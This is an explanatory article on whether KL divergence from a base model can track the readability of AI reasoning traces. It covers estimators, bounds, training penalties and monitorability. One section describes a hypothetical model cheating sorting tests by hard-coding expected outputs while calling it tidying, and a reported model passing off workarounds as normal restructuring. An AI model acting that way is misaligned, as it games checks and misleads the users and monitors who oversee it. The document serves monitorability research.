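# KL divergence from the base model as a measure of drift in AI reasoning traces

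## What do "KL divergence from the base model" and "readable reasoning" mean?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use it during training to track how far a model's choice of words has moved from that of the base model, the one they started with. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers want that reasoning to stay readable so that people and automated monitors can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several of the large AI laboratories, warned that the reasoning may drift from legible English as developers scale up reinforcement learning. KL divergence would be an easy way to measure that drift if it rose as readability fell.

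### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" 0.4 and "floor" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the computer draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) formally define a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, where the probability of a string is the product of its next-token probabilities, including that of the end-of-sequence token.

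A base model is a model trained to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text. Developers can then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example texts, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and those that earn higher rewards become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. The text it writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

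Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding only results that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI used this method to train DeepSeek-V3-Base directly into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT. For each question, the training system sampled 16 responses and checked their final answers, either by comparing a boxed result with the correct answer in mathematics or by running test cases for code. It then made responses with above-average reward more probable and the others less so. A further reward checked only that the reasoning sat between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek-AI describes rewarding the model "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

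This procedure doesn't grade the wording of the reasoning. Suppose the question is 17 × 23. One response reads "seventeen twenties are 340, seventeen threes are 51, together 391", and another reads "340 51 vantage → 391 ok". Both end in 391 and earn the same reward, so training reinforces both the plain sentence and the shorthand. Korbak and colleagues write that pure outcome-based training puts no pressure on the reasoning except to help reach a correct answer. If the shorthand led to correct answers more often, training would favour it.

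Training can still put some indirect pressure on the wording of traces. The same weights produce the trace and the final answer, so training the answers to please human readers can change the style of the traces too. The policy also starts with the habits of human writing it acquired as a base model, which are the main reason traces are readable to begin with. DeepSeek-AI still reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had poor readability and mixed English with Chinese in its traces. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. This reward put direct pressure on wording and slightly lowered the model's performance.

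### KL divergence in its two directions

At a single position in a text, the policy and the base model each have a distribution over the next token. The KL divergence of the policy from the base is

KL(policy || base) = sum over all tokens of policy(token) × ln[policy(token) / base(token)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm, ln. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models gives a different quantity, KL(base || policy), which averages over the base model's distribution instead of the policy's.

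For example, a base model with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, might give each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy might give A 0.9 and B 0.1.

| Token | Policy | Base | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.529 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.294 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.161 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805 |
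| Sum | | | 0.368 nats | 0.511 nats |

Reverse KL, KL(policy || base), is high when the policy often writes what the base model would hardly ever write. Forward KL, KL(base || policy), is high when the policy rarely writes what the base model often writes. Suppose A and B are the only possible outputs. If the base model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy never writes B, reverse KL is 0.693 nats and forward KL is infinite. If the base model gives B a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, reverse KL is 2.76 nats and forward KL is 0.69.

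Reverse KL is therefore the more natural choice for measuring strange wording, because it grows large when the policy often uses a token that is very improbable under the base model. The usual KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model, also uses this direction. But the 0.368 nats in the table came from the policy favoring one of two tokens that were equally likely under the base model, not from strange wording.

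The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are not used consistently in the literature. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, uses them as above and adds that the SFT loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the example data to the model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the divergence with the reference model first "reverse", which is forward KL in Lambert's usage. Readers can tell which one a paper has measured only from its formula. From here on, "KL" alone means KL(policy || base).

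### From one token to a whole trace

Reasoning traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a rule known as the chain rule connects the divergence at single positions (token-level KL) with the divergence over whole responses (sequence-level KL):

sequence-level KL = sum over positions of the average token-level KL, with the preceding text written by the policy

The proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that a string's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging each token's log-ratio over everything the policy might write gives the token-level KL at that position. The same proof covers responses of different lengths if the vocabulary includes the end-of-sequence token.

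Reverse KL counts a disagreement between the models only as often as the policy's own text reaches it. A two-position version of the example shows this. At the first position, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5 each, for a KL of 0.368 nats. After an A the two models agree completely, and after a B they differ by the 2.76 nats of the extreme case. The policy writes B only a tenth of the time, so the sequence-level KL is 0.368 + 0.1 × 2.76, or about 0.644 nats. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that forward KL also splits into a sum over positions. The text still comes from the first model in the formula, but in forward KL that is the base model, which writes B half the time. Forward KL is 0.511 nats at the first position and 0.69 after a B, so the total is 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.85 nats.

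Because the sequence-level figure is a sum, it grows with length. For responses of a fixed length it equals the length times the mean token-level KL, a relation that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses in its derivations. Compare two invented traces:

| Trace | Tokens | KL per token | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 0.05 nats | 10 nats |
| Long | 4,000 | 0.01 nats | 40 nats |

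The long trace has drifted four times as far as the short one when measured by total KL divergence, but the short one has drifted five times as far per token. The "average per token" is also ambiguous for a batch that contains both traces. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.03 nats, while dividing the total of 50 nats by all 4,200 tokens gives 0.012.

This matters when reading a training log. Lambert's sample code for monitoring KL sums the log-ratios over the whole sequence, and DeepSeek-AI reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. In such a run, the summed KL would rise even if the wording at each position stayed as close to the base model as before. A per-token average removes the effect of length but can hide a large change in a small share of the tokens. The long trace's average of 0.01 nats could come from a slight shift at every token,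 or from 40 tokens at 1 nat each and no change in the other 3,960.

### The base model and the reference model

The KL in a training log usually measures distance from a reference model, the frozen model used to compute the KL penalty, which may not be the base model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that it can be an earlier version of the policy, a model after SFT or some other starting point. Some recipes also change the reference model during training. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the researchers reset the reference model from time to time because the KL term had begun to dominate the training objective and hold back further learning.

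Right after such a reset, the reference and the policy are the same model, so the KL between them is zero, but the policy's distance from the base model has not changed. In the two-token example, suppose that the policy's probability for A climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps and that the developers reset the reference after each step. The logged KL peaks at 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.037 nats, returning to zero after each reset, while the KL from the base model ends at 0.368 nats. Adding up the four peaks gives only about 0.104 nats. The only safe way to learn the distance from the base model is to keep the base model and score the policy's text with it.

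A model described as "base" may already have been trained to reason. NVIDIA's researchers call their starting point the "initial base model policy", but it was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. A low KL from that model would mean that the policy still writes like a distilled reasoning model, but it would be little evidence of how close the policy is to ordinary human text. Some developers also train without a reference policy. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipe for the Chinese model Kimi K3 has neither a reference policy nor a KL penalty, so KL from the base model has to be measured separately.

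### Legible, faithful and monitorable

"Readable reasoning" can also mean that a trace is legible, faithful or monitorable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a human with the same language abilities as the user can follow the trace. Confused or wrong reasoning can still be fully legible. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation inside the model that actually drove the output. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the model's actions, such as whether the model is about to cause harm.

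Each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a sorting function so that it passes its tests.

An illegible trace might read "srt idx slip, overshadow −1, 边界 ≤ not <, vantage clean, go." The repair is honest, and these fragments record the steps that led to it. An AI monitor that can interpret such shorthand might even confirm that nothing is wrong, but the user cannot follow the trace.

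An unfaithful trace can still be easy to read. For example, a model might write, "The loop stops one element early, so I will extend it by one and run the tests again," when it copied the finished patch from a comment in the file and would have done so whatever was wrong with the loop. The reason stated in the trace then played no part in the answer.

For a failure of monitorability, take: "I will move the expected outputs into a helper module and have the function look them up there." The sentence is clear, and it describes the plan that the model carries out. The plan is to cheat, since the function now returns stored answers and sorts nothing, yet a monitor told to flag cheating could take it for routine tidying. A stronger monitor might catch it with no change to the trace. Guan and colleagues make the same point with a faithful trace in French and a monitor that knows no French. (If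 the user had written in English, that trace would fail on legibility too, because Emmons and colleagues require the language of the prompt.)

Legible traces can still be hard to monitor, which matters for evidence about KL. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite Google DeepMind's assessment that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models although its traces remain legible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower monitorability than for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes most of the gap to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Reduced legibility plays a smaller part. On some impossible coding tasks, the model tended to describe its workarounds as normal restructuring of the code, which OpenAI called somewhat more ambiguous and less legible. Monitorability also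 depends on the monitor. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of language models the code, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer for a set of security problems. The jury still graded the analyses less accurately than a rule that always gave the most common verdict. If a KL figure tracked monitorability in cases like these, it might be tracking the length of the traces or the weakness of the monitor.

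The question is whether a higher KL(policy || base), in total or per token, goes with less legible reasoning traces across checkpoints, runs and models. Checkpoints are snapshots of one model during a single training run, so KL and legibility may move together only because both change during training. Separate runs from the same base model allow a better test, since the developers can vary one setting and hold the rest fixed. Different models have different base models and often different vocabularies, so a nat per token does not mean quite the same thing for each of them.

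## Why would distance from the base model be expected to reveal unreadable reasoning?

Researchers first added KL divergence to the training of sequence models because models that learned from reward alone tended to stop producing sensible sequences. A penalty on distance from the original model kept their output recognizable. If staying close to the base model preserves ordinary language, a large distance from it might be a sign that the language has changed.

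### How the KL penalty entered training

The early experiments used melodies and molecules rather than prose. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key. A frozen copy of the original network scored every note, and the training penalized the new network for diverging from it. For comparison, they trained another network on the rules alone. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, which is what random notes would score with 38 options at each step.

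The frozen copy did not prevent every kind of degeneration. When Jaques and colleagues applied the method to strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules, the network tended to generate simplistic molecules with many carbon atoms. They attribute this partly to the original network, which already gave carbon a high probability. A bad output adds little to the KL divergence if the original model gives it a high probability.

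Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. The model continued excerpts from books by 24 tokens, and human labelers chose the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. A reward model, a second network that learned to predict these choices, then scored the policy's responses. The training reward for each response was

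reward − β × ln[policy(response) / reference(response)]

Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which here was GPT-2 fine-tuned on books. The labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also trained a model with no KL penalty, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. It answered quite different prompts with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. A bonus for varied output did not help, so the penalty did more than keep the model's choices diverse.

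Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL for some experiments and let a controller adjust β:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error), where error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

When the KL is above its target, β grows by up to 2% per update and pulls the policy back toward the base model; when the KL is below the target, β shrinks. The targets over 24 tokens were 6 nats for descriptive text (0.25 per token) and 10 nats for cheerful text (0.42 per token).

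A bug in the same project showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty in a way that left the pull towards natural language intact. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

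*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its KL penalty measured distance from the model after SFT, not from the pretrained base. The penalty's stated purpose had also changed to limiting over-optimization of the reward model, in which the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

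That concern is weaker when a program checks the answers, and many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits the KL. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that outcome rewards of this kind allow the language of a trace to drift arbitrarily far.

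### The policy that the penalty favours

Suppose that the reference model is the base model. Training with the penalty then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy || base)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the reward term is not enough by itself. With β at zero, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, however strange they are. With a positive β, the optimal policy is

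best(response) = base(response) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to get reward = β × ln[best / base] + β × ln Z, and put this into the objective. The base terms cancel, and what remains is β × ln Z − β × KL(policy || best). Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the last KL is zero, which happens only when the policy equals the best one.

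Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. In the earlier example of 17 × 23, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The base probabilities below are invented.

| Response | Reward | Base | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain sentences | 1 | 0.300 | 0.758 | 0.997 |
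| Correct, shorthand | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.699 | 0.239 | 0.0001 |
| KL from base | | 0 | 0.45 nats | 1.20 nats |

Plain sentences remain 300 times as likely as shorthand at either value of β. As β shrinks further, the policy approaches the base model with its wrong responses removed, and the KL approaches ln(1/0.301), or 1.20 nats. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that this filtered base model has the lowest KL of any policy that always answers correctly. This minimum KL therefore depends on how often the base model already succeeds, not on the length of the trace. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the minimum is 6.9 nats.

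Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the base model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. The proof assumes the family of policies has a geometric property that neural networks do not generally have. In practice, DeepSeek-R1-Zero still mixed languages in its traces.

### The argument for KL as a proxy

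Practitioners already use KL as a rough alarm. According to Lambert, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because in their experience higher values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. To turn this alarm into a measure of readability, one has to accept three premises:

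1. The base model writes readable text.
2. Unreadable text is very improbable under the base model, including after whatever the policy has already written.
3. The policy does not spend most of its divergence on something other than unreadable wording.

The base model's text is mostly readable because it imitates human writing, but its raw samples are not all good. To improve the quality of their reference model's text, Ziegler and colleagues lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely.

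Whether unreadable text is improbable under the base model depends on what comes before it. A base model would rarely open a solution with "340 51 vantage → 391 ok", but after twenty lines in that style it may well predict another, because language models tend to continue a text in the style it began in. The change of style would then raise the policy's KL mostly at the start, and its token-level KL could fall while the trace remained unreadable.

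The premise about which changes produce the divergence is the most doubtful. In the example above, a policy that always wrote the shorthand would have a KL of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. A policy that always wrote one particular plain solution would have the same KL if that solution also had a base probability of 0.001, and every word would be readable. Ziegler and colleagues' policies reached a KL of 6 or 10 nats by making fluent prose more vivid or cheerful.

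If the first two premises hold, a low KL mathematically guarantees that most traces are readable. Inferring unreadable traces from a high KL also requires the third premise, and that inference has no mathematical guarantee.

### How much a low KL guarantees

Sort all possible traces into readable and unreadable ones. Let e be the probability that the base model writes an unreadable trace, p the probability that the policy does, and K the sequence-level KL in nats. Lumping traces into two groups discards information about how the models differ, so it can only lower the KL or leave it unchanged. The KL between the two groups is therefore at most K:

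p × ln(p / e) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − e)] ≤ K

The left side splits into three parts. The first is p × ln(1/e), the cost of writing text that the base model avoids. The second, p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), is never lower than −ln 2, a value it reaches when p is one half. The third, (1 − p) × ln[1/(1 − e)], is never negative. Dropping the third part and replacing the second with its minimum gives p × ln(1/e) − ln 2 ≤ K, and so

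p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/e)

The table gives the resulting limit on the share of unreadable traces.

| KL of the whole trace | e = one in a thousand | e = one in a million | e = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 nats | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 10 nats | no limit | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 100 nats | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If one in a million of the base model's traces is unreadable and the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 5 nats, up to 41% of the policy's traces could be unreadable. This bound is close to the true worst case, because a policy that drew 41% of its traces from the base model's unreadable ones and the rest from the readable ones would have a KL divergence of 4.99 nats.

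Long traces quickly exceed the KL up to which the guarantee holds. A trace of 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token has a KL of 100 nats. If e is one in a million, the limit disappears at about 13 nats, or 1,300 tokens. For 100 nats to imply any limit, e would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁴. The base model's probability of producing an unreadable trace could be that small if only traces garbled from beginning to end count as unreadable, but nobody could check this by sampling from the model.

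Applying the bound to short stretches of text recovers part of the guarantee. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token stretch has an average KL of 1 nat. Suppose that the base model, continuing from any text the policy might have written, would produce an unreadable stretch no more than once in a million times. Then, on average, at most 12% of the policy's stretches are unreadable. This condition is demanding because it has to hold even after the policy has begun to write in shorthand. The bound also covers only the readability of individual stretches, and a reader can be unable to follow a long trace even when every 100-token stretch makes sense.

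These limits describe the worst case, in which the policy's text is as unreadable as its KL divergence allows. Reinforcement learning favors unreadable text only if it earns more reward. Actual traces could therefore be far more readable than the bound requires, and we can only learn how much more from experiments.

### KL as a measure of over-optimization

Researchers have tested KL as a measure of other side effects of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to study how a policy's real quality changes as the policy optimizes an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, then optimized policies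 against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, they fitted these curves:

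best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, so KL was also a consistent measure across model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

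KL was much less successful for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. The KL of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n, while the KL of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and some targeted changes add little KL but alter the policy's behaviour a great deal. The two methods' results matched more closely when compared by proxy score than by KL.

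The same problem would affect readability. Suppose again that one in a million of the base model's responses is unreadable. Best-of-n with n = 60,000 has a KL of 10 nats, and at that KL the general bound allows up to 77% of responses to be unreadable. But best-of-n can return an unreadable response only if at least one of its 60,000 samples is unreadable, and the chance of that is at most 60,000 in a million, or 6%. This 6% limit does not apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same 10 nats.

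Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty acted much like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If readability behaved the same way, a penalty would slow the loss of readability but would not make the traces clearer at a given distance from the base model. A curve relating KL to readability might then predict the readability of later checkpoints from one training recipe, but it would be a poor basis for ranking different recipes.

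### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Forgetting is a closer analogue, since writing readable prose is one of the abilities a base model brings to training. Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts how much of its earlier abilities a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Each run used either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and coding. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

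To find out why, they built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network learned to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even image. They measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy at recognizing items of clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was forward KL, KL(starting model || trained model), measured on the new task. A quadratic function of forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

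| Predictor in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(start \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the summed absolute differences in probability | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure came close to forward KL in predicting forgetting, but reverse KL was only 0.03 behind. This is encouraging for readability, because training logs usually record reverse KL. They also went beyond correlation by running SFT on labels chosen to keep the KL as low as possible, and the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

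The relationship was weaker in language models, where the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and they note that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Other groups have found weaker correlations. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each combination of model and task had only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the model's internal circuits, on the view that KL between outputs does not fully predict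 forgetting. It reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did.

A strong link between KL and forgetting would not show whether KL also tracks readability. The six benchmarks score a model's answers, and a model could keep those scores while its reasoning became much harder to follow.

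## How is KL divergence estimated from reasoning text?

Sequence-level KL divergence is an average over every trace the policy could generate, and there are too many to enumerate. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different traces of exactly 1,000 tokens. Amini and colleagues point out that the set of all finite strings is infinite, and that nobody should expect an efficient way to compute the divergence exactly for neural language models. Researchers therefore sample traces from the policy and estimate the average from those. They run the base model on the same traces and record the probability each model assigned to each token.

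### Three estimates from a single token

Those two probabilities are enough for a rough estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that many training libraries follow, compares three formulas. Writing r for base(token) / policy(token), they are:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ × (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average over the policy's tokens is exactly the KL. k3 adds r − 1 to it. Over the policy's tokens r averages to 1, because weighting base/policy by the policy's probabilities leaves just the base model's probabilities, which sum to 1. The addition therefore changes single readings but not their average. Statisticians call an estimator unbiased if it is right on average, as k1 and k3 are and k2 is not.

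In the two-token example, where the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the estimators behave as follows:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading when the policy writes A | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Reading when the policy writes B | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

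k1 is negative whenever the policy writes B, although a KL divergence never is. Replacing negative readings with zero looks harmless, but *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that it makes the estimate biased. Here it would raise the average from 0.368 to 0.529. k3 avoids the problem because it cannot be negative. It also has a reputation for being less noisy than k1, but in this example it is slightly noisier.

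k3 does help a great deal when the two models are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value and that of k3 only 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats the advantage had nearly gone, with 2 times against 1.7. The two-token example follows the same pattern. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.9, the KL is 0.005 nats, and the standard deviations are 0.1 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. Averaged over a trace of 1,000 such tokens, k1 would still come out negative about 6% of the time. Anyone who wants to compare the KL of single traces with their readability would need the precision of k3 or something better.

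k3 is at its worst when the policy has almost stopped writing something that the base model writes often. Suppose that the policy gives B a probability of 0.001, so that the true KL is 0.685 nats. k3 reads 0.193 for every A and 493 for the rare B. About four in five batches of 200 tokens contain no B, and in those batches k3 averages 0.193, less than a third of the true value. k1 reads 0.692 in the same batches.

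Amini and colleagues saw this kind of failure on real text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, had it write 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, and estimated its KL from the model before that fine-tuning. k1 gave 6.76 nats and k3 gave 6.28. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The largest k3 estimates often came from negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model seldom wrote but the original model wrote readily. They applied k3 to whole responses, where the ratios of all the tokens multiply, so a hundred tokens with an r of 1.2 each give a ratio of about 80 million. Training recipes usually apply k3 to each token and add up the results, which avoids that product.

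### Summing over the vocabulary

The KL divergence at any single position can be computed exactly. The models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the software can sum policy × ln(policy/base) over all of them instead of using only the token that the policy wrote. Amini and colleagues call this the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, after a general technique for reducing noise by averaging exactly wherever possible. The policy still has to write the trace, because the distributions at each position depend on the text before it.

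In the two-token example with a single position, the estimate is 0.368 nats whichever token the policy samples. In the two-position version, the models agree after an A but differ by 2.76 nats after a B, so the estimate depends on which token the policy samples first. Its standard deviation is 0.83 nats, compared with 1.11 for k1.

On the movie reviews, the new estimator cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. This roughly halves the variance, so k1 would need about twice as many samples to match it. Amini and colleagues also used the new estimator for the KL penalty in training, and reward and KL varied less across five repeated runs. Among 36 models trained with different values of β, half with each estimator, the new estimator accounted for 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

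Amini and colleagues present a proof that their estimator never has a higher variance than k1, but this fails for whole traces. Suppose that after a B the policy always writes one particular token, to which the base model gives a probability of 0.2. For a trace that starts with B, k1 is −1.609 + 1.609 = 0, and for one that starts with A it is 0.588, so its standard deviation is 0.18. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator replaces the first token's term with its average, 0.368, but still adds 1.609 after a B. It therefore gives 1.977 for B and 0.368 for A, with a standard deviation of 0.48. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports a similar effect on real prompts. The estimator it tests reduced the variance for every pair of models and helped most when the models were close. In the best case, it reduced the variance as much as using 17 times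 more samples would have. On some individual prompts, however, the variance rose, typically by 13%.

Summing over the vocabulary can take a lot of memory. A trace of 4,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 has 600 million next-token probabilities per model, compared with 4,000 for k1. If the goal is only to measure KL, the software can compute the sum at each position and then discard the distribution. During training, it often has to keep the distributions, so many developers store only the most probable tokens at each position. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the top 16 tokens held most of the probability and took 144 MiB per batch.

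A short list of tokens can hold most of the probability and still miss most of the divergence. Suppose that the policy gives an odd token a probability of 0.1, that the base model gives it one in a million, and that the policy otherwise keeps the base model's proportions. The full KL is 1.06 nats. If the software keeps only the base model's top 16 tokens, it drops the odd one, and the remaining terms sum to about −0.09 nats. If it also rescales both lists to add up to one, as is common, the result is exactly zero. Researchers studying readability most need to detect this kind of change, and they would catch it by keeping the policy's top 16 tokens instead.

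Whether truncation matters in practice is disputed. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) cites one report that keeping 128 tokens carried a penalty of 0.11 nats. Another report found that truncation dropped tokens critical to decisions about using tools, even though the tokens it kept held 99.99% of the probability. Two methods account for the missing tail, and both give unbiased estimates. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the missing tokens into one extra entry and uses the sampled token to correct for the differences inside it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the KL exactly on the policy's top tokens and draw one more token from the rest.

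### Why a correct value can give the wrong penalty

Training with a KL penalty requires the gradient of the KL as well as its value. The gradient is the rate at which the KL changes as the model's weights change. An estimator can be correct on average and still produce the wrong gradient, because the policy determines both the log-ratio of each token and how often each token comes up.

Developers either add the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, or subtract it from the reward. If the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates its formula and treats the tokens as fixed. If it is in the reward, the software treats the estimate as a plain number, and reinforcement learning makes tokens with a smaller penalty more probable. OpenAI put the penalty in the reward for InstructGPT. DeepSeek-AI put k3 in the loss for DeepSeek-R1, following the group relative policy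 optimization (GRPO) algorithm.

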